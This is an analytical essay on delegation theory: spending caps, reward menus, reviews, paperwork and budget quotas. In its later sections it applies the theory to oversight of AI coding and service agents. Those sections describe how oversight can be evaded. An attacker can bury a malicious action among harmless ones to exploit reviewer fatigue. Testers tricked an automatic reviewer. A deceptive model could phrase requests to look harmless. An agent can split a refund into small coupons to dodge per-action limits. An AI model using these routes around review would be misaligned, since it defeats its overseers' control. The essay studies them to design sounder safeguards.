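So if payments to the agent cost the firm money, the cap does almost as well as the best contract. But this assumes that the agent cares as much about a wrong order, measured in money, as the firm does. An employee usually has much less at stake, so a smaller bonus is enough to align them with the firm. For the agent that overspends by $2,000, full alignment costs less than the best cap if the agent's stake is below about 15% of the firm's. For many employees, the side effects of performance pay that Holmström described are probably a better reason to use a cap than the size of the bonus.

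A principal may also be able to promise payments but not to leave the decision to the agent. The best contract then fully aligns the agent's interests with the principal's in some states and does not try to in the others. In the version Krishna and Morgan published in 2008, the gains from contracting are greatest when the two parties' preferences differ moderately.

### When the firm misjudges its agent

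If the firm bases the charge on a wrong estimate of the agent's bias, the agent is left with a bias equal to the error. Suppose the firm thinks that its agent overspends by $3,000 when the true figure is $2,000. The agent then spends $1,000 too little on every order, and the loss is 0.01, still much lower than the 0.0293 under the best cap. For this agent, the charge beats the best cap as long as the estimate is within about $1,710 of the true figure.

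The firm also has to know how strongly the agent cares about getting its favourite amount. If the agent cares half as much as the firm believes, the charge moves its orders twice as far as intended, and an agent that used to spend $2,000 too much now spends $2,000 too little. The firm doesn't need to know this to set a cap, because an agent that takes the permitted amount nearest its favourite does so however much it cares.

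A charge works worst when a large bias is rare. In the earlier example, where nine agents in ten add nothing and one adds $5,000, the best charge proportional to the order corrects for the average bias of $500. The nine good agents each underspend by $500 and the bad one still overspends by $4,500, for a loss of 0.0225. The best cap gives a loss of about 0.0140, because it hardly affects the good agents.

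The firm can also combine a cap with a charge, so a reward schedule that it chooses freely and sets well is never worse than a cap alone. The combination protects against malfunctions, which a charge alone may do nothing to stop.

### When the overseer has its own bias

A firm may leave the choice of limits or rewards to an overseer. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak but trusted AI system that oversees a stronger one. The overseer cannot do the task itself and does not see the right order, but it does learn the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. It has a bias of its own, w, so it wants orders of θ + w. The firm chooses how much power to give it:

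- **Approval:** the overseer either gives the stronger system full discretion or imposes a fixed order of $5,000.
- **Permission sets:** the overseer chooses which orders the stronger system may place.
- **Rewards:** the overseer attaches any reward it likes to each order.

In the numerical example, the overseer is biased towards spending $1,000 too much. The stronger system's bias is $3,000 with probability p and zero otherwise.

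An overseer that can only approve or reject approves both types. It approves the system that overspends by $3,000 because it considers that system only $2,000 off, even though the firm would be slightly better off with the fixed order. The firm's expected loss is 0.09p.

An overseer that chooses permission sets caps the biased system at $9,000, while the firm would have chosen $7,000. The overseer also makes the unbiased system order at least $2,000, because it considers that system too frugal. The expected loss is about 0.0027 + 0.0607p.

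An overseer that sets rewards gets exactly what it wants, so every order is $1,000 too large. The loss is 0.01, no matter how likely the stronger system is to be biased.

Approval is therefore best if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Permission sets are best from there to 11/91, or about 12%, and rewards are best above that. The ranking also depends on the overseer's bias. If p is 5%, rewards are best when the bias is below about $580, permission sets are best from there to about $830, and approval is best above that. With more power, the overseer can make better use of what it knows about the stronger system, but it can also impose more of its own bias.

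The comparison leaves out a simpler option, in which the firm sets one cap itself, knowing only p. The formula for an unknown bias gives a cap of 1 − 0.3√p, and the last column of the table shows the resulting loss.

| Chance that the system is biased | Approval | Permission sets | Rewards | Firm's own cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 11% | 0.0099 | 0.0093 | 0.0100 | 0.0073 |
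| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 |

The firm's own cap does better than approval and overseer-chosen permission sets at every value of p, and better than rewards until p reaches about 15%. In this example, an overseer with a $1,000 bias is worth having only if the stronger system is fairly likely to be biased, and in that case the overseer should set rewards.

### A reward menu that keeps the overseer honest

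The firm can do better still by restricting which rewards the overseer may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of rewards that brings the loss to zero, even if the firm knows only an upper bound on the size of the overseer's bias.

Each schedule on the menu corresponds to one possible bias of the stronger system, b̂. For orders from zero to $10,000, it charges −2b̂·a, which cancels a bias of exactly b̂. It also permits one action far above this range and one far below it, and forbids everything else. If the overseer's bias is at most $1,000 in either direction, these two actions could be orders of $16,000 and minus $6,000, where a negative order might mean selling off stock.

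The rewards for the extremes are set so that the stronger system chooses neither extreme if the overseer has picked the right schedule. Suppose the overseer understates the bias by $1,000 to get the larger orders it prefers. The stronger system then wants $1,000 more than the right amount. When that amount exceeds $10,000, which happens in one case in ten, the system jumps to $16,000. Overstating the bias leads to jumps in the other direction. The overseer dislikes these jumps more than it likes the extra $1,000, so it picks the schedule that matches the true bias, and every order is right.

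This requires the overseer to know the stronger system's bias exactly. If the overseer underestimates the bias by $500, one order in 20 jumps to $16,000, and the loss is about 0.022, more than any figure in the table above. The stronger system must also respond to the rewards exactly as the model predicts, the rewards must cost nothing, and the firm must be willing to let the extreme orders go through. A firm that uses spending limits to rule out disasters could not use this menu, because the menu depends on disasters remaining possible.

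### When the agent signs contracts with suppliers

So far the agent has only picked an amount. A real purchasing department negotiates with suppliers, who know their own costs. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a firm that cannot deal with the supplier directly but can restrict the offers its department makes. Each offer is a menu of quantities and prices from which the supplier chooses.

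Suppose a department wants to buy one machine. The department values the machine at between $0 and $10,000, with every value equally likely, and the firm values it at 80% of the department's valuation. The supplier's lowest acceptable price is also equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10,000, and only the supplier knows it. The department's best take-it-or-leave-it offer is half of its valuation, while the firm would prefer an offer of 40% of that valuation. The firm should let the department offer anything up to $3,333. The averaging rule for caps also gives $3,333, because the limit binds when the department's valuation is above $6,667, and the firm's preferred offer in those cases averages $3,333.

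Thereze and Vaidya prove that a rule of this kind is best in general. The department can make any offer up to a cutoff, and if it values the goods highly enough to want to offer more, it must make the offer at the cutoff. The firm can enforce this with a cap on expected spending. In the example the cap is $1,111, because the supplier accepts a $3,333 offer one time in three. The result holds for almost any structure of supplier costs, and even for competing suppliers. It requires that the gap between the two valuations not shrink as the department's valuation rises, and that the prior meet a condition, which the uniform distribution does.

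A cap on expected spending is hard to audit because an invoice shows only what the firm actually spent. Under further conditions, the firm can instead publish a maximum price for each quantity and let the department offer any combination of permitted deals. The main condition is that higher-cost suppliers are more common than lower-cost ones. Otherwise, the department could remove the middle quantities from its menu so that low-cost suppliers switch to larger orders. Expected spending could then exceed the intended cap even though every deal stays within the listed maximum prices.

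Thereze and Vaidya also work out what the firm loses by letting the department deal with the supplier. A central mechanism could collect reports from the department and the supplier and hide each one's report from the other. Honesty and participation would then have to be worthwhile for the supplier only on average. When the department makes the offer, the supplier can infer from it what the department knows, so the deal has to be worthwhile for the supplier in every case.

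Restricting the offers one party can make sometimes works as well as using a central mechanism. For example, a manufacturer selling through a dealer can earn as much as it would from the best auction by tying the wholesale price to the resale price and buying back unsold goods. But the choice matters a great deal when two partners jointly own an asset that should go to whichever of them values it more. A central mechanism can achieve this when their shares are similar enough. If one partner makes the offers instead, no restrictions on those offers can achieve it, whatever the shares, because a partner with a low valuation expects to give up the asset for less than their share is worth and so refuses to take part.

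### What "near-optimal" means

Anyone who calls a simple rule near-optimal has to specify the benchmark, how close the rule comes to it, and whether the comparison is of value or loss. The benchmark could be the best permission set, the best contract or the first best, which is what the principal would get if it knew everything the agent knows. In the purchasing example, the first-best loss is zero, so no cap's loss can be within any fixed multiple of it. The best-known guarantees are about value.

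Many of them concern an agent that searches for options and proposes one. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, the first such model was in Armstrong and Vickers's *A model of delegated project choice* (2010). In that model, the principal can check the proposed project but not the alternatives. Armstrong and Vickers identified the best rules under particular assumptions about payoffs.

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) instead examines how much a principal can lose by using a simple rule. The agent examines n candidates, and the principal accepts any proposal whose value to the principal is above a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the principal gets on average at least half the value they would get by choosing directly from all n candidates, however the agent's interests differ from theirs.

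In the proof, the threshold is the median value of the best candidate, ignoring ties. Half the time, at least one candidate passes, and the principal gets at least the threshold. For each candidate, there is at least a one-half chance that no other candidate passes, and in that case the principal also gets any amount by which that candidate exceeds the threshold. On average, the principal therefore gets at least half the threshold plus half the sum of all the candidates' expected excesses. The best candidate's expected value is at most the whole threshold plus the whole sum, so the principal gets at least half that value on average.

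If a candidate's value to the agent is unrelated to its value to the principal, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Suppose a buyer collects three quotes, each of which would save the firm between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The best quote saves $750 on average. If the firm accepts any quote that saves at least $717 and the buyer picks among those for reasons unrelated to the savings, the firm saves about $543 on average, or 72% of the first best. If the principal can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent, it can demand more of the proposals the agent likes most, and the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that none of these figures can be improved under the same assumptions.

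Later work extends the guarantees to agents that propose several items at once. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) shows that the principal can secure half of the first best, up from a previous guarantee of a quarter, under a class of constraints called matroids, which includes limits on the number of items from each category. In one example, the agent may choose any two of three items. Two are always worth 1 each to the principal, while the third is worth 12 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Without restrictions, the agent takes the two safe items, for a value of 2. If the principal accepts at most one safe item, the expected value rises to 4, compared with a first best of 4.75.

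A fixed budget for items with different prices is not a matroid. For such constraints, *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee from about 11% of the first best to just over 41%, and shows that no rule can guarantee more than about 48%. A single threshold on the proposal's total value guarantees 30%.

All these rules set a minimum value to the principal, which the principal has to be able to check. A spending cap restricts only the price, and its guarantees are much weaker. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a firm that lets a specialist choose a piece of equipment. The firm knows the prices, but only the specialist knows the quality of each brand. Unlike the firm, the specialist does not care about the price. If the values of the options are independent, some budget limit gives the firm at least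 a third of the value it would get from the best permission set.

That benchmark may itself be far below the first best. Suppose there are ten options, each with an independent 10% chance of being useful, and the agent always prefers the option with the largest bias, useful or not. A firm that knew which options were useful would find at least one 65% of the time. Under any permission set, the agent picks a useful one only 10% of the time. With n options, each having a 1/n chance of being useful, the ratio between these two rates grows without limit as n increases.

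Even the guarantee of a third disappears if the agent has an alternative of uncertain value that the firm cannot forbid. But a third is the worst case, and a typical budget limit may do much better. A firm with a list of options can also use a computer to search for a better permission set. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, but *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) gives an efficient way to get as close to it as the firm wants. If the firm can pay to inspect options, *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) gives a rule that earns at least a third of what the best mechanism would, provided delegating itself costs nothing.

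Bergemann and colleagues found caps to be "near" optimal in simulations that compared them only with other permission sets. They report this in a footnote to the part of their paper on test-based caps, without giving figures or describing the simulations.

The three earlier examples give a rough check on how much other permission sets could improve on test-based caps. No menu of permission sets can do better than giving each agent its own best cap, which the firm could do if it knew each agent's capability and bias. In all three examples, the firm's loss under the best test-based caps was within 1% of its loss with that knowledge, so other permission sets could have reduced the loss by 1% at most. This supports the footnote. If the firm had the same knowledge and could also use free rewards, its loss would be zero wherever the agent was able to place the right order.

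## Deciding what happens to requests above the cap

So far the firm has refused every order above its cap. When it really needs $10,000, an $8,000 cap leaves it $2,000 short. It could instead have someone check large requests, demand tiresome paperwork for them, or let the agent exceed the limit and accept a penalty. Each alternative lets some justified large orders through, but each has its own drawbacks.

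### When a review is worth its cost

For the agent that adds 25% to every order, the best cap is about $8,333 if all order sizes are equally likely, and the loss is 0.0093. Suppose a manager can investigate a request and find out exactly how much the firm needs. The investigation costs the firm as much as an order that is off by $1,000, which is a squared loss of 0.01.

A review is worthwhile when refusal would leave the firm more than $1,000 short. With the $8,333 cap, that means needs above $9,333. Reviewing them lowers the loss only slightly, to 0.0087, because the cap is now too high. It was set at that level partly because of the largest needs, which now go to the manager.

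The averaging rule gives the new cap. This agent reaches a cap of c when the need is 0.8c, and the manager takes over at some higher need, t. The cap should equal the average need between those two points, so t = 1.2c. A review that costs κ becomes worthwhile at t = c + √κ. Together these give

c = 5√κ and t = 6√κ.

With κ = 0.01, the firm should cap unreviewed orders at $5,000 and review needs above $6,000. When the need is $6,000, the agent would like to spend $7,500. This policy reduces the loss to 0.0060. Reviewing every order would give a loss of 0.01, which is worse than having no reviews.

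| A review costs as much as a miss of | Cap without review | Review needs above | Share of orders reviewed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,500 | $3,000 | 70% | 0.0020 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | 40% | 0.0060 |
| $1,500 | $7,500 | $9,000 | 10% | 0.0090 |
| $1,667 or more | $8,333 | never | none | 0.0093 |

The threshold changes this gradually only because the padding grows with the order. For the agent that adds a flat $2,000, reviews are worth either a lot or nothing. If a review costs more than a $2,000 miss, the firm should never review requests. If it costs as much as a $1,000 miss, the firm should allow $1,000 without review and review every need above $2,000.

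The firm also has to stick to the rule. An agent that needs $5,500 would willingly submit to a review, because it prefers $5,500 to $5,000. Once the manager has done the review and confirmed the need, the firm will want to approve the request. But if it always does so, agents will escalate every need above $5,000, and the loss will rise to 0.0067.

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) calls this kind of rule a threshold with an escape clause: the agent either stays below the threshold or asks for verification and gets the efficient action. The paper shows that this rule is best if verification is cheap enough. When verification costs more, the principal may do better to verify only intermediate actions and let the agent take lower or higher ones without verification. That rule is hard to explain to an auditor, and it requires a principal that can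 commit to inefficient choices. If the principal can't, a threshold with an escape clause is always best.

### Audits and spending accounts in firms

Earlier research on capital budgets found a similar rule. In the model in *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996), headquarters gives a division an initial amount to spend, and the division can ask for more at the risk of an audit. As under a plain cap, the division still invests too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't. *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) describes delegation as a way to save on investigations, so a firm delegates more when investigations cost more. The caps in the table rise for the same reason.

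Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, explains why a cap arises when headquarters can pay a manager but not fine one. The manager values each dollar of investment as much as γ dollars of pay, with γ below 1. With a single project, every report that headquarters does not audit must leave the manager equally well off, or the manager would always make the most rewarding one. A manager with a small project therefore receives some pay, which falls by γ dollars for each extra dollar invested. Once pay reaches zero, investment cannot rise without an audit. The better the project beyond that point, the further the capped investment falls short of what the project warrants, and headquarters audits when the shortfall would cost more than the audit.

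When projects keep arriving, headquarters can also discourage overspending by making today's spending reduce what the manager can spend later. Malenko's best mechanism gives the manager a spending account that headquarters refills over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without asking anyone. For a project above a set size, the manager can apply to headquarters, which audits the project. If the manager's claim is true, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves the account balance unchanged. If the claim is false, headquarters punishes the manager as severely as it can, by ending all future investment and pay.

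The account makes the manager careful because a dollar spent on a weak project can't be spent on a strong one. An audited project doesn't need this discipline, so headquarters has no reason to charge it to the account. An audit costs the same whatever the project's size, while the harm from draining the account grows with the size of the project. Above a threshold size, headquarters should therefore audit a project even if the account could easily cover it.

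This result holds only if audits are perfect and the manager cannot leave. If several kinds of audit are available, Malenko finds that larger projects should get the more accurate and expensive audits, and that headquarters and the division should share the cost of medium-sized projects. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, also finds that it is best to audit only large amounts, though this can change if departments can carry unspent money into the next year.

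### Paperwork as a price

A tedious form can sort requests even if nobody reads it. In the review example, the firm wanted agents with needs between $5,000 and $6,000 to settle for $5,000. Suppose an agent must fill in a form to ask for a review, and the form bothers the agent as much as being $2,000 away from its favourite amount. An agent that needs $6,000 is then indifferent between asking and settling, so only agents with larger needs ask. The loss returns to 0.0060 without any stubbornness from the manager. The form is worth having if it costs the firm less than about a sixth of what a review costs.

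Economists call such burdens money burning, because they hurt one party without benefiting the other. Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, give bureaucratic procedures as their leading example. They show that the best contract can include such burdens even when the principal can also make payments, as long as those payments have a lower limit, such as a minimum wage. A firm that cannot fine its buyer for large orders can still require extra paperwork for them.

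Burdens can replace the cap altogether, but they soon become expensive. For the agent with the flat $2,000 bias, burdens that corrected every order would average about seven times the loss under the best cap, as much as the bonuses needed for full alignment. Paperwork alone is therefore better only if the firm bears less than about 15% of the burden, but an employer pays for most of the hours its staff spend on forms. Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, give general conditions under which the best rule includes burdens, and simpler conditions under which a plain cap is best when burdens are not available.

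### Limits that the agent can break

Some limits are enforced only by the threat of a penalty. A government can exceed its own deficit rule, and a manager can sign a contract first and apologise later. Halac and Yared also study such rules in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*.

In the purchasing example, an agent that breaks the limit spends the amount it prefers, which is $2,000 more than the firm needs. The firm does better than it would at the cap only if the need exceeds the cap by more than $2,000. That never happens with an $8,000 cap and needs of at most $10,000, so the firm would want a penalty that deters every breach. The agent would have to mind the penalty at least as much as being $4,000 short of its preferred amount.

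Suppose the worst available penalty is only as bad for the agent as a $3,000 shortfall. The agent then breaks the $8,000 cap whenever it needs more than $9,000, and the loss is 0.0310. If the firm raises the cap to $9,000, the loss is the same but the agent never breaks the cap. Penalties usually harm the firm too, through disputes or lost goodwill, so the higher cap is better.

Letting the agent breach the cap for a penalty is useful when very large needs are possible but rare. If an emergency occasionally requires $20,000, a strict $8,000 cap leaves the firm $12,000 short. If the agent minds the penalty as much as a $5,000 shortfall, it will breach the cap in the emergency but not in ordinary cases, and the firm will spend only $2,000 more than the emergency requires.

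Penalties and paperwork deter people from requesting more than a cap allows because people dislike them. An AI agent can fill in a form with almost no effort, and its user usually has no penalty to impose, so the remaining options are to refuse requests above the cap or review them.

### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

The best data on review comes from coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent works freely, and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask.

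Users approve almost every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that they accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Many also avoid being asked. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let almost anything run, for example by allowing every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed all commands beginning with "python".

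This makes the effective limit much looser than the official one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

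Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, though a plan also gives them more to disagree about. For better evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

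Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work was at risk. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each harmless prompt makes the next check worse.

### Why a low threshold can weaken review

The review example assumed that the manager always discovers the true need, however many requests arrive. If the manager's attention runs out, a lower threshold adds reviews of little value and makes the valuable ones less reliable. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands reads about 5,900 prompts for each dangerous command caught, and a reviewer who catches 5% reads 20,000.

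Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An automatic guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. Sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% with the highest risk scores lets 42% through, even though the guard passes some dangerous actions on its own.

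An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the simulated guard escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard escalates 26%, the attack has no chance of success until the attacker adds more than about 100.

Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and any curve that falls steeply enough will make it best to escalate fewer than all requests. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is generous. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, which suggests that fewer prompts would help but would not be enough.

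Evidence from ordinary work supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the rise could still reflect justified trust in the agents. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. A system that asks less often because people approved past requests could therefore be responding to their tiredness rather than their trust.

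### Handing the review to another AI system

Both companies now leave most of these decisions to a second AI system. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions go ahead, and so do edits within the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. A classifier checks the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

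*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handles these requests in Codex. Users previously had to choose between frequent prompts and full access with no enforced limits. Now a separate agent decides on requests to act outside the sandbox. In a typical batch of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox boundary doesn't change.

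The automatic reviewer approves requests even more often than people do, but it also catches many more bad ones. It refused 90.3% of staged cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. An approval rate is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer. A firm needs to know how many bad requests get through, and it can find out only by planting some.

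Cheaper review also changes where the cap should be. In the purchasing example, it lowered the cap and led to more reviews, which an automatic reviewer can handle without getting tired. People can then concentrate on the few requests that justify careful reading, much as headquarters in Malenko's model saves its most expensive audits for the largest projects. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

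The automatic reviewers are also fallible. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. Unlike a fixed spending limit, such a reviewer guarantees nothing, so a firm still needs a hard limit on anything it cannot risk losing.

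### Requiring more confidence for riskier actions

Microsoft has argued that agents should escalate only actions that are high-impact or uncertain, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine impact and uncertainty in one rule. An agent may proceed without asking if the probability that the action is authorised is at least α(R), a threshold that never falls as the seriousness of the action, R, rises. An action is authorised if the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed a permitted procedure and stayed within its authority. In their example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and must escalate anything beyond that.

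They propose the rule without testing it or saying how fast α should rise, but a simple calculation gives one answer. Let p be the probability that the action is authorised, H the harm if it is not, κ the cost of asking, and q the chance that the reviewer stops an unauthorised action. Asking is worthwhile if (1 − p)qH exceeds κ, so the agent should proceed when

p ≥ 1 − κ/(qH).

If asking costs $5 and the reviewer is perfect, an agent needs to be 90% confident that an action is authorised to skip asking when the action could do $50 of harm, and 99.9% confident when it could do $5,000 of harm. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold falls to about 26% for the $50 action but only to about 99.3% for the $5,000 one. An inattentive reviewer is therefore a reason to stop asking about small matters, but barely changes when the agent should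 ask about serious ones.

The agent making the request is a poor source for p because its training rewards it for finishing the task. Both companies therefore leave the estimate to a separate model, and Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. Estimating p is still the hard part. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the classifier let through about nine of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, such as by taking a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite its history.

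## Limiting many decisions together

An agent with an $8,000 limit on each order can still spend $10,000 by placing twenty $500 orders. Human buyers can split orders too, and public purchasing records show orders bunched just below the amounts at which stricter rules begin.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested this weakness in a system that controls what an AI customer-service agent may do. The system stopped a $500 refund but let through ten $50 coupons, because each was within the limit for small payments. Chen's repair adds up everything a merchant gives one customer within a rolling period. At the study's prices, a running total alone would still let out seven coupons, worth $350, before it reached the limit. The repaired system therefore assesses the whole series before it releases the first coupon, which works only if the agent proposes the coupons together.

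Even an agent that never splits an order can cost the firm a lot under a cap on each order. With the best cap of $8,000, the agent that adds $2,000 still pads every order that should be below $6,000. Its errors on larger orders average out to zero, so the firm overspends by an average of $1,200 per order, or $120,000 over 100 orders. A limit on the total keeps the overspending from building up and also gives the agent a reason to use what it knows in the firm's interest.

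### Ranking four requests

Suppose an engineer runs four projects and would like an extra machine for each. A machine is worth its price in half of all projects, and only the engineer knows which ones. If the firm decides on each project separately, the engineer will ask for a machine every time, so half the firm's decisions will be wrong whether it always agrees or always refuses.

Now suppose the firm provides exactly two machines and lets the engineer place them. The engineer puts them where they are most useful, which is also what the firm wants.

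| Projects that need a machine | Probability | Wrong decisions out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 or 4 | 1/8 | 2 |

The share of wrong decisions falls from 50% to about 19%. The firm still cannot find out how useful each machine would be, but it no longer needs to, because the engineer has to rank the projects.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved a general result of this kind in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. Each participant reports its preferences on many copies of the same problem and must make each possible report as often as the matching preference is expected to occur. The organiser then acts as if the reports were true. As the number of copies grows, the share of wrong decisions goes to zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit a 1982 paper by Townsend with an early version, in which a limit on how often someone may claim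 a low income brings risk-sharing close to efficiency.

The theorem has three main conditions. The problems must be independent of one another, each participant's total payoff must be the sum of its payoffs on the separate problems, and the target rule must be efficient, so that no other rule would make some participants better off on average and none worse off. Efficiency removes the gain from swapping two reports. (In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, and the theorem stands with the looser bound.)

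The theorem describes a limit and gives no rate. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, supply one. For a single agent with K decisions and m possible choices in each, a well-chosen quota keeps the expected share of wrong decisions at or below

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

This gives 25% for the four projects, compared with the actual 19%, and 5% for 100 projects. Halving the error takes four times as many decisions. A doctor who must divide 200 patients among three medicines under a quota gives at most 10% of them the wrong medicine. A university that imposes a four-grade curve on a class of 100 can be sure only that, on average, no more than 26% of students get the wrong grade.

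More choices weaken the guarantee because one mismatch can cause several wrong decisions. Suppose two students deserve an A, one a B and one a C, but the curve requires one each of A, B, C and D. The instructor could give one of the A students a D, so that only one grade is wrong. An instructor who finds that too harsh will give one A student a B, the B student a C and the C student a D, so that three grades are wrong.

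A wrong quota does similar damage even across many decisions. If a regulator underestimates the need for one of three medicines by one percentage point, up to 2% of patients get the wrong medicine. Ball and Kattwinkel also show that, without payments, no other way of linking the decisions has a better guarantee for every set of cases.

Their condition on the target is weaker than efficiency. It requires that the agent cannot gain, on average, by swapping the decisions meant for different cases. If a firm wanted machines to go to the projects where the engineer valued them least, its target would fail this condition, and no quota could achieve it.

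### Capping the total amount

The purchasing agent chooses amounts instead of placing machines, but a fixed total works in the same way. Over K orders, the agent's total loss is

Σ(aₖ − θₖ − b)² = Σ(aₖ − θₖ)² − 2bΣaₖ + 2bΣθₖ + Kb².

The first term on the right is the firm's own loss. If the firm fixes the total, Σaₖ, the agent can't change any of the other terms, so it divides the money exactly as the firm would, even if the firm doesn't know the bias.

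Suppose four orders should be $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000, but the agent prefers each to be $2,000 larger. With a separate $8,000 cap on each order, the agent orders $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $8,000, so the first three are $2,000 too large. With a $20,000 cap on the total instead, it takes $2,000 off each of its preferred orders and gets all four right.

The firm does not know in advance that the four needs will add up to $20,000. It can set a ceiling on the total by applying the averaging rule from the single cap to the average need across the orders. When all order sizes are equally likely, the best ceiling for four orders is about $21,400, far below the $32,000 that four separate caps allow. The ceiling does worse than separate caps if every need is large. With needs of $6,000, $7,000, $8,000 and $9,000, it leaves each order $2,150 short.

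Such draws become rarer as the number of orders grows, because large and small needs offset one another. The loss per order approaches 1/(12K), whatever the bias. The table shows the typical miss for the agent that adds $2,000, assuming it knows all its needs before it divides the money.

| Orders under one limit | Separate $8,000 caps | Best ceiling on the total | Fixed list of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
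| 1 | $1,713 | $1,713 | $2,887 |
| 4 | $1,713 | $1,322 | $1,826 |
| 16 | $1,713 | $720 | $990 |
| 100 | $1,713 | $289 | $406 |

In *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, Frankel (2016) shows that a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions can be the best rule when the agent's biases are constant. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, this result also assumes quadratic losses and normally distributed states, so it does not cover the uniform example. More generally, Frankel finds that suitably shaped caps come close to the first best when there are many independent decisions.

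A budget corrects only an agent that wants too much of everything. The timid buyer from the earlier example could meet any reasonable total and still keep every order too close to the middle. The firm could instead fix the list of order sizes, say $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000, and let the buyer choose only which purchase gets which size. The loss, shown in the last column of the table, is then 1/(6(K + 1)). This is about twice the loss under a budget when K is large, but it is the same for every agent that prefers larger orders for larger needs.

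*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) explains when to use each rule. The principal is unsure of the agent's preferences and wants the best result possible if those preferences are the worst they could be. The best rules make every possible agent behave as if it shared the principal's preferences. Such a rule may be a ranking, a budget or a quota that the agent uses up over time, depending on which preferences the principal can rule out. The principal still has to know how often each state occurs, or the list of sizes will be wrong.

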